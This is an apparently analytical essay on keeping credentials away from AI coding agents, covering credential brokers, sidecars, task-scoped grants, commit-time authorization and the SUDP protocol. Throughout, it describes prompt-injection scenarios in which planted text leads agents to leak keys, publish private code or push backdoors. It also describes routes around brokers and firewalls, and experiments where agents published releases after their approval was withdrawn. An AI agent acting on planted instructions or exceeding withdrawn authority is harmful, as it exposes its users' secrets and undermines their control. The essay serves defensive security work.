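GitHub Agentic Workflows lets teams run agents on GitHub's build service. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent runs in its own container, and GitHub keeps the secrets in separate containers. An API proxy holds the token for the model, and a gateway starts the MCP servers and holds their keys, including the token for GitHub. A firewall limits which sites the agent can reach.

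This design keeps out of the agent's container the two secrets that Guan's attack took from Claude Code Security Review, the model's key and the GitHub token. The harness runs in that container and never receives them, so reading its environment file would not reveal them.

According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the API proxy doesn't check which program inside the agent's container is calling it, so an infected package there could use the model at the team's expense. The document also describes a more permissive mode for the many coding agents that need access to the runner's own software. This mode gives the agent read and write access to the runner's home folder, which may hold key files, and to its temporary folder, the route used in the attack on OpenAI's Codex repository. GitHub hides selected locations behind empty folders, but the agent could still read a key in any location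 GitHub missed.

Anthropic redesigned its hosted agent service for a similar reason. *Scaling Managed Agents* says that code written by Claude originally ran in the same container as the credentials, so an injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. An attacker with those tokens could have started new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens' permissions, but this would have required guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with them. It instead moved the harness out of the container and put the tokens for outside tools in a vault. When Claude calls one of these tools, a proxy fetches the token from the vault, and not even the harness sees it.

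For Git, Anthropic instead uses the repository's token to copy the project into the sandbox during set-up, then builds the token into the sandbox's connection to the repository. The agent can push and pull without handling the token, but Anthropic does not say whether the token is stored in the sandbox. If it were in the project's Git settings, the agent could find it there, as the review agent did in *GitInject*.

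Pluto Security examined the service and confirmed that vault credentials stay out of the sandbox. It also reported that the sandbox has unrestricted internet access by default, so a hijacked agent could still send out source code or customer data. Even when that access is restricted, the sandbox can reach some of Anthropic's infrastructure.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine. The virtual machine gets a per-session token with reduced permissions, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's own login. An outside report showed that planted instructions could make the agent use an attacker's key to send files to the attacker's account at an approved service. In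 response, Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only the session's token.

Anthropic prefers to keep credentials outside the agent's environment, where the agent can't leak them no matter who makes the request. An internal exercise in February 2026 illustrates why. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that asked it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, among routine set-up steps. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Safeguards that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect, because the request came from the user.

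Other companies have built similar systems. Vercel's sandbox firewall adds credentials at the edge of the network, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* also lists products from Cloudflare and LangChain. Infisical sells a broker, so it benefits from presenting the approach as an industry trend, but the designs from GitHub and Anthropic are also evidence of one.

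### A healthcare company's plan for a sidecar

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. They ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and used Claude as their model. Maiti is an executive at the healthcare company Commure and also runs nFactor Technologies.

An audit on 11 March 2026 found four serious problems on three of the nine machines. One agent's shell configuration file exported 12 API keys, including a GitHub token and credentials for Amazon's cloud. Every user on that machine could also read the file holding all of the agent's credentials. A second machine had the same permission problem, and a third exported a cloud key. The company fixed all four problems the same day. Some .env files containing tokens were still in the agents' project folders when Maiti wrote the paper.

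Maiti's remedy is a sidecar, a helper container that runs next to the agent's container and holds all the agent's keys. The agent sends its requests to the sidecar over a local connection, and the sidecar adds the key and forwards them. It also limits the requests' destinations, number and size. The extra step should add little delay, since Maiti reports that the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

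The paper calls the architecture deployed and reports a 90-day hardening programme, but its dated stages cover only 36 days, from 3 February to the audit on 11 March. At the time of the audit, the agents still kept their credentials in .env files. The sidecar was part of the system the company was moving to, and Maiti reports no test of the sidecar. The audit is good evidence of how keys build up around working agents, but the paper offers no evidence that the sidecar solved the problem.

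The agent can apparently also bypass the sidecar. It reaches the sidecar at a local address, which suggests that the two share a pod, a group of containers with one network address. Kubernetes applies network rules to the whole pod, so the agent could contact any site the sidecar is allowed to contact, without going through the sidecar's limits or log. The agent would have no key of its own to use there unless planted text supplied one.

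The other gap concerns the AI agent that carried out the audit, which had login access to all nine machines. Maiti recognises that it is the most valuable target in the fleet. Under the new design it is also allowed to contact Google Cloud's metadata address, so it could get credentials without going through the sidecar.

### Corvic's test of its own vault

Kenney and colleagues tested a working broker, their own company's Corvic Security Vault. On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments in the product's sandbox. In each, the sandbox had one connection to an outside service. They decided beforehand what would count as a secure result for each of 16 checks, and all 16 passed.

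| What they tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| Searching the sandbox's environment variables | 20 variables, none resembling a credential |
| Reading the process's environment file | The file opened, but contained no recognisable secret |
| Looking in 12 usual places for key files | No files |
| Contacting the Amazon and Google metadata addresses | No answer within six seconds |
| Calling GitHub with no credential in the code | GitHub accepted the call as authenticated |
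| Calling three sites that repeat back what they receive | No credential in the replies |
| Calling OpenAI's API, which had no connection set up | OpenAI refused for lack of a credential |

The successful GitHub call matters because a sandbox with no network access would also have leaked nothing. It shows that the broker was supplying a credential while the other checks failed to find one.

The other connection was to FRED, a database of economic statistics. FRED rejected the request because it expects the key in the request's address, and the stored settings put it in a header. No key leaked, and Kenney and colleagues scored security separately from whether a connection worked, so the failure doesn't count against the 16. But it qualifies the claim that a proxy gateway works with any service, since someone has to set up each one correctly.

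Kenney and colleagues ran a fixed set of checks rather than a prompt injection attack, and they say that running an established set of such attacks would be the most valuable next step. They did not test redirects, OAuth token renewal, browser tools, or what happens if an attacker takes over a service that the broker trusts, or verify how the vault encrypts its keys or separates one customer from another. The results are good evidence that the key was not in the obvious places, but they don't show how well the broker would withstand a determined attacker.

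### Traffic that avoids the broker

Programs can ignore proxy settings. Anthropic notes that most common tools follow them, but that the standard web request function in Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, ignores them by default. A hijacked agent can also write a program that ignores them.

If the agent has no credential of its own, a direct call usually fails. In ZenML's demonstration, the agent could reach the wiki without the proxy, but the wiki rejected the request. A second copy of the key is a greater danger. Hartman describes an agent that finds a credential in an environment variable, a file or another program's memory and uses it directly, bypassing all the broker's limits and records. A team that installs a broker also has to remove the old keys, as with federation.

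Hartman recommends using the network to force traffic through the broker, for instance with firewall rules that block direct connections to any service the broker handles. GitHub similarly redirects web traffic to its firewall in Agentic Workflows. The set-up program drops its permission to change this redirection before it starts the agent.

A firewall that doesn't decrypt traffic can be bypassed. By default, Anthropic's open-source sandbox checks the site name the program supplies, and Anthropic warns that code inside the sandbox may be able to use an approved name to reach a different site. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check where the request is really going.

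Hartman also suggests comparing each service's log with the broker's. A call that appears only in the service's log means someone used the credential outside the broker. This works well for the proxy gateway, where every legitimate call passes through the broker. With token issuing, the agent calls the service directly, so the team can only check that each call used a token the broker had issued.

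### Credentials that come back or go astray

A broker keeps the key out of the request that the agent writes, but the service's reply goes back to the agent. Some services have test pages or error messages that repeat the request they received. If the reply includes the header that the broker added, the agent can read the key.

Kenney and colleagues' test with the three sites that repeat requests doesn't cover this, because the broker had no rule for those sites and so sent them no credential. They didn't try the harder case, where the page that repeats requests is on GitHub or another service that does receive the key.

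A broker can search each reply for the key before passing the reply to the agent. This works better than ordinary secret scanning because the broker has the exact value. The search can still miss an encoded or shortened copy, so it is safer to allow only the parts of a service that the agent needs and to exclude any that repeat the request in their reply.

A broker that replaces a placeholder with the real key should do so only in the field where the service expects a credential. If it replaced the placeholder wherever it appeared, an attacker could use planted text to make the agent write the placeholder in a public comment, and the broker would publish the real key.

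A service can also answer with a redirect, which tells the caller to try another address. If the broker follows it and sends the same headers, the key goes to the new address, which may belong to an attacker. A safer broker returns the redirect to the agent. If the agent follows it, the broker checks the new request against its rules and attaches no key unless a rule covers the address. Kenney and colleagues recommend preventing redirects from moving credentials, but they did not test whether Corvic's product does this.

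### All the keys in one place

A broker moves many agents' keys into one system, so a single break-in can expose them all. Kenney and colleagues cite an early warning from June 2024, when the AI platform Hugging Face found that someone had gained access to secrets its users had stored for their hosted applications. Hugging Face advised affected users to replace them.

A larger case in March 2026 involved LiteLLM, a gateway that thousands of companies use to reach models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, so it often holds keys for many providers. Anthropic lists it among the proxies that can attach credentials for Claude Code. According to Hartman, attackers in a campaign known as TeamPCP put credential-stealing malware into LiteLLM packages on PyPI. The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, model API keys, .env files and database passwords from any machine that ran the infected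 versions. Hartman estimates that the attackers took more than 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities, though these figures appear to cover the whole campaign and not only LiteLLM.

The attackers' code ran inside the program that held the keys, so they did not have to deceive a model, and keeping keys away from agents would not have stopped them. The theft of SSH keys and .env files is also a reason to run a broker on a machine with no other secrets.

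Hartman splits the broker into two components. The first decides whether to allow a request and never handles credentials. The second delivers credentials but acts only on signed decisions. It has no shell and limited network access, and erases each long-lived key from memory after use. *CapSeal* instead uses one component to grant permissions, enforce them and record their use. This makes it harder for an agent to find a gap between those functions, but an attacker who takes over the component gains access to everything the broker controls.

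Splitting the broker doesn't remove all the risk. Hartman accepts that the delivery component must briefly hold the real key to obtain a short-lived one, and rates a break-in there as critical. A proxy gateway also holds a working credential each time it forwards a request.

Posta also acknowledges that agentgateway's database of users' tokens is a valuable target. Solo's commercial version encrypts the tokens and keeps the master key in a separate key service, and another program must authorise each decryption. A thief who copied the database would get nothing usable. An attacker running code inside the gateway could still collect tokens as agents used them, but would have to stay there to get more, giving the team time to notice.

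Teams also have to choose whether to write a broker or install one. Anthropic found that across its products the established isolation software held up, while a proxy it had written failed. That is a reason to install well-tested software, but LiteLLM was also widely used, which made it worth attacking. Giving each agent its own small broker, as in Maiti's design, limits what one break-in exposes. Separate brokers don't help against an infected update that reaches all of them at once, so a team should pin the version it runs and try each new one on a broker that holds only test keys.

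## Limiting what an agent can do with access it never sees

A broker keeps the key away from the agent but still attaches it to every request its rules allow. An attacker who controls the agent through planted text can therefore make it send a permitted but harmful request, such as one that pushes bad code to a repository. Preventing this requires limits on the actions the agent can take.

### The confused deputy

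The problem is older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write to files in that directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

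The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, but could not specify which to use for each file. Hardy explains that refusing file names in other directories would have broken legitimate uses, and refusing only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then let programs choose between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

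Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises access to it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and could not have supplied one for the billing file without having access to it.

An agent that reads a stranger's issue while it has a maintainer's write access is in the compiler's position. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, states that a strict capability system rules out the confused deputy by design, because a program can use only the access it has been given. That is true of access unrelated to the task, but an agent that has to write to a repository needs a capability for that repository, and planted text can still influence what it writes.

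### One poisoned issue under three grants

Suppose a company has a public repository for its website and a private one for its payment system. A maintainer asks an agent to fix a website bug that a stranger has reported in an issue. A broker adds the GitHub token to each request, so the agent never sees it. Hidden text in the issue tells the agent to copy the payment code into the public repository and to put a backdoor in the bug fix.

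The outcome depends on the grant, meaning the rule that tells the broker what to allow:

```
broad grant
    any operation on any of the company's repositories

task-scoped grant
    read the repository "website"
    push to its branch "fix-1042"
    expires in one hour

task-scoped grant with approval
    read the repository "website"
    push one exact commit to its branch "fix-1042"
    once, after a maintainer has approved that commit
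```

With the broad grant, the broker adds the token to every request, and the payment code becomes public. The attacker could also have the agent delete branches or change other projects. The broker only keeps the attacker from stealing the token, so the attacker loses access when the maintainer stops the agent.

The task-scoped grant protects the payment code because the broker refuses to let the agent read it. The backdoor still reaches the branch because the agent's job is to push there. It does no harm until someone merges the branch or a build runs the code. If every push starts a build with access to secrets, the code runs as soon as the agent pushes it.

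If the maintainer must approve the exact action, they see the proposed change before the broker pushes it. A commit's ID is a hash of its contents, so the agent can't substitute different code after the maintainer approves it. If the maintainer overlooks the backdoor, the broker still pushes it.

| What the attacker wants | Broad grant | Task-scoped grant | Task-scoped grant with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
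| Steal the token | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Publish the payment code | Succeeds | Prevented | Prevented |
| Push a backdoor to the permitted branch | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds only if the maintainer approves it |
| Change the code after approval | No approval to get around | No approval to get around | Prevented |

### What each credential proves

A broker or service can't make these distinctions from the credential alone. Surapani and colleagues compare what the common types establish, which in the repository example comes to this:

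| Credential | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The caller has the key | Whether the caller is the agent or a thief |
| OAuth token | A user gave an application a kind of access | Which task and which change the user had in mind |
| OpenID Connect login | A certain person logged in | Whether that person allowed this push |
| Sender-constrained token | The caller controls the matching private key | Whether planted text led to the request |
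| Workload identity | A certain program is running | Which user and task the program is working for |
| Verifiable credential (a signed set of claims that other organisations can check) | An issuer vouches for claims about the agent or its permissions | Whether the service trusts that issuer and reads the claims the same way |

Surapani and colleagues conclude that a team has to combine several types and still check each action. They illustrate this with a hypothetical example. A user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The system refuses both the salary lookup and the email because the task covers only reading the calendar, so it does not have to recognise the invitation as an attack.

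A check at the email service can detect a valid token and an outside recipient, but without more context it has to allow all such emails or none. A check in the harness can consider that the request came from an invitation, but it misses any call that bypasses the harness. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in both places.

### Authority that narrows at each hand-over

Agents increasingly pass parts of a job to other agents, often along with all their own access. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) found nothing in the defaults of the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen that limits what a hijacked agent can do with its access. MCP's authorization rules gave partial protection but did not narrow access as it passed from one agent to the next.

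They built a broker that issues a new token at each hand-over:

1. The first agent receives a token that traces back to a person's grant.
2. To delegate part of the task, it asks the broker for a token for the second agent.
3. The broker issues a short-lived token that works only for the second agent and permits no more than the first agent's token did.
4. The broker checks every tool call against the token's limits, without consulting a model.
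5. If someone revokes a token, all the tokens derived from it stop working.

In the repository example, the agent that reads the issue could have permission only to read issues, so planted text could not make it push code. But its summary may pass the planted instructions to the main agent, which has write access. Surapani and colleagues cite research in which a malicious instruction spread between connected agents in this way. Narrowing an agent's permissions therefore works best if the main agent accepts only a restricted answer, such as a category from a fixed list.

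Dantuluri and Sundi tested four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent seeking wider permissions, and a compromised second agent. All four succeeded against a typical set-up with one shared bearer token, but the broker blocked them all. It also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged or altered tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised second agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 under the shared token. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

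The 1.5 is more informative than the 8,100, which is the size of the simulated environment. The forgery result mainly confirms that the signatures work. A hijacked agent can still use its narrowed grant, so the broker stops a confused deputy only when the harmful action falls outside that grant. The tests used no live model, and the broker was an unreleased demonstration of about 160 lines. Both authors work at VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

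### Checking authority when the change takes effect

A narrow grant can also go out of date while the agent works. A maintainer may withdraw approval for a release after the agent has read it but before the agent publishes. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service checks authority in the same indivisible step that makes the change. The service requires all of the following:

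- a live approval for this exact change;
- facts that still match those the approval relied on, such as the version of a file;
- completion of any earlier steps the change depends on;
- a request that matches the approval in target, operation and content;
- a run, or branch of work, that nobody has cancelled.

A single approval must meet every condition. Written formally, with J for an approval and c for a condition, the rule is the first line below and not the second:

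∃J ∀c: c holds for J

∀c ∃J: c holds for J

A service that checks each approval condition separately can accept a change that nobody currently approves. Suppose a manager approves an edit to version 7 of a support ticket, and the ticket then moves to version 8. A second approval covers version 8, but the manager revokes it. The service still allows the edit, because the first approval is still active and the second is for the current version.

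Products have had simpler failures of this kind. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws in Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw, all since fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had not covered, such as running a command with arguments it had not shown the user. In the other five, the approval still applied after a later change, such as a rewrite of the approved script. Since 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, they don't show how common the problem is across products.

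In an experiment that closely resembles the repository example, agents running in OpenHands fixed old bugs in a Python library and published the result to a Git repository. In some runs, the release service withdrew approval for production after the agent had read it. When the repository did not check the approval, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 12 attempts to publish after a withdrawal, and all 12 succeeded. With the check, no agent published to production without a valid approval, and all 12 runs that had one published successfully. When the check blocked publication after a silent withdrawal, the agents published to a separately approved test site in 11 of 12 runs, as their instructions allowed, and stopped in the other. The code passed its tests even in the unauthorised releases, so a benchmark that measured only working code would have counted them as successes.

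Telling the model about a change helps, but it is not enough. In another experiment, the prompt stated that the agent could act only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. The approval or a condition then changed, and each model was told of the change in 36 runs and not told in another 36. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 runs when it was not told and in one when it was. Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30 runs and none, and the smaller Gemma 4 31B in 34 and 10. In LangChain, another agent framework, a change could come after the model's last turn, when the model could no longer react. LangChain then carried out 28 writes without authority, and the added check refused all 28 in matching runs.

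Santos-Grueiro's software added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of 47 to 57 milliseconds, compared with a simpler authorizer doing the same checks. Simultaneous writes are a bigger practical problem. When 16 workers tried to change the same item at once, only one succeeded, because its write changed the version that the others' approvals relied on. Several agents pushing to one branch could have the same problem.

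The check has to happen inside the service that makes the change, or in a step tied to it. Santos-Grueiro controlled the Git repository in the experiment, but a team that puts a broker in front of someone else's service can check just before forwarding a request, which leaves a short gap between the check and the change. For approvals held in a separate system, the paper proposes a single-use reservation for the exact change. It stays valid until it expires, even if someone withdraws the approval.

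### Signing one operation at a time

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, describe a protocol for approving the exact action. Its full name is the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, and what the user delegates is a single use of a secret, not the secret. A custodian, which can be a broker, stores the secret in encrypted form. To push a commit, the agent, the user and the custodian would go through these steps:

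1. The agent makes its usual request, with a reference in place of the token.
2. The custodian's side turns the request into a standard description of the operation, including the target, the method and a hash of the content.
3. The custodian adds a random value that works only once and sends both to the user's device.
4. The user reads the description and approves it with a passkey, a login key that the device protects. The passkey signs the operation and also produces a key that can unlock the stored secret.
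5. The custodian checks the signature, unlocks the secret, makes the request and returns only the result to the agent.

The passkey signs this value:

β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

Here o describes the operation, r is the random value, H is a hash function, ‖ joins pieces of data, and the label identifies the protocol. If planted text makes the agent change the target or the content after approval, H(o) changes, β no longer matches, and the custodian refuses the request. The same approval can't start a second session because r works only once.

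SUDP also reduces the danger of keeping many keys in one broker. An attacker who copies the custodian's stored data can't decrypt it without a user's passkey, but one who controls the custodian while it is making a request can still read the secret from memory. Preventing that requires special hardware, so Yu and colleagues claim only six of their seven security properties for the protocol itself. Their proofs are done by hand, and they leave machine-checked analysis to later work.

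In a benchmark of SUDP, a request took 1.21 milliseconds through the protocol and 0.45 milliseconds directly, so the cryptography adds little delay. The test used a software imitation of a passkey and no human, so it didn't measure the main delay, which is the time a person takes to read and approve each operation.

### Tasks without clear limits

All of these designs need someone to state what a task requires, which is often hard to do in advance. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to "triage these tickets". The user gives a goal, and the agent works out the operations as it goes. If the grant is too narrow, the job fails, so developers are tempted to make it broad.

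One response is to give an agent narrow access at first and add more when an operation needs it, and MCP's authorization rules of July 2026 include a procedure for this. Surapani and colleagues also describe PAuth, a research system that derives limits from the user's request, but they warn that requests can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for too much access. Santos-Grueiro's results show that a badly drawn limit can cause unnecessary refusals. When an approval depended on the version of the whole ticket, a change to a field the agent had never read still caused three or four refusals for each model.

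Many services also offer only coarse permissions. An OAuth scope may allow an application to send email without limiting the recipients or the content. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a paper that describes agents' access to most services as all or nothing. The usual solution is to enforce finer limits outside the service. SUDP's custodian, for example, uses whatever credential the service already accepts and enforces the user's limits itself. This works only if every request goes through the custodian and the custodian can interpret each one. To restrict an agent to one branch, the custodian has to parse Git's protocol to determine which branch a push would change.

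Even precise limits on single actions don't control what an agent can do by combining those actions. If an agent has permission to read customer records and to post on a public page, planted text can make it read the records and then post them. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits an agent's cumulative use of information to what the task requires. Until one exists, it is safer not to give both permissions to the same session, as Meta's Rule of Two recommends.

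### When people approve by habit

Requiring approval of the exact action is only as reliable as the person who approves it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high rate does not prove carelessness. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

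The technology blog Hyrax reports stronger evidence from Anthropic's tests. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and missed the other 116. Anthropic used results like these to justify letting the classifier decide by default, so it had an interest in the result.

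Surapani and colleagues reply that systems should ask people for approval less often and show them more information when they do. They would let low-risk reads proceed with narrow tokens and a log, have the service check medium-risk operations, and ask a person only about serious ones, such as payments, deletions, permission changes and deployments. The approval prompt should show the exact operation and the sources that influenced it. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how many prompts are too many.

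Yu and colleagues reply that SUDP doesn't require a prompt for every request. A user can sign a list of operations at once, or a standing grant that covers repeated use until it expires. But a standing grant to push to one branch has the same weakness as the task-scoped grant, because planted text can determine what the agent pushes. Yu and colleagues also accept that SUDP will carry out a dangerous operation if the user signs it, and they have not measured how many approvals people can handle well.

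The decline over a session is a reason to ask for approval less often. But the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start, so fewer prompts may not be enough. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. This suggests that people read more closely when they can see the whole change, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. For the repository agent, one review of the finished commit therefore seems better than a prompt for each command. The task-scoped grant should be in place first, because it keeps the payment code private even when the reviewer isn't reading closely.
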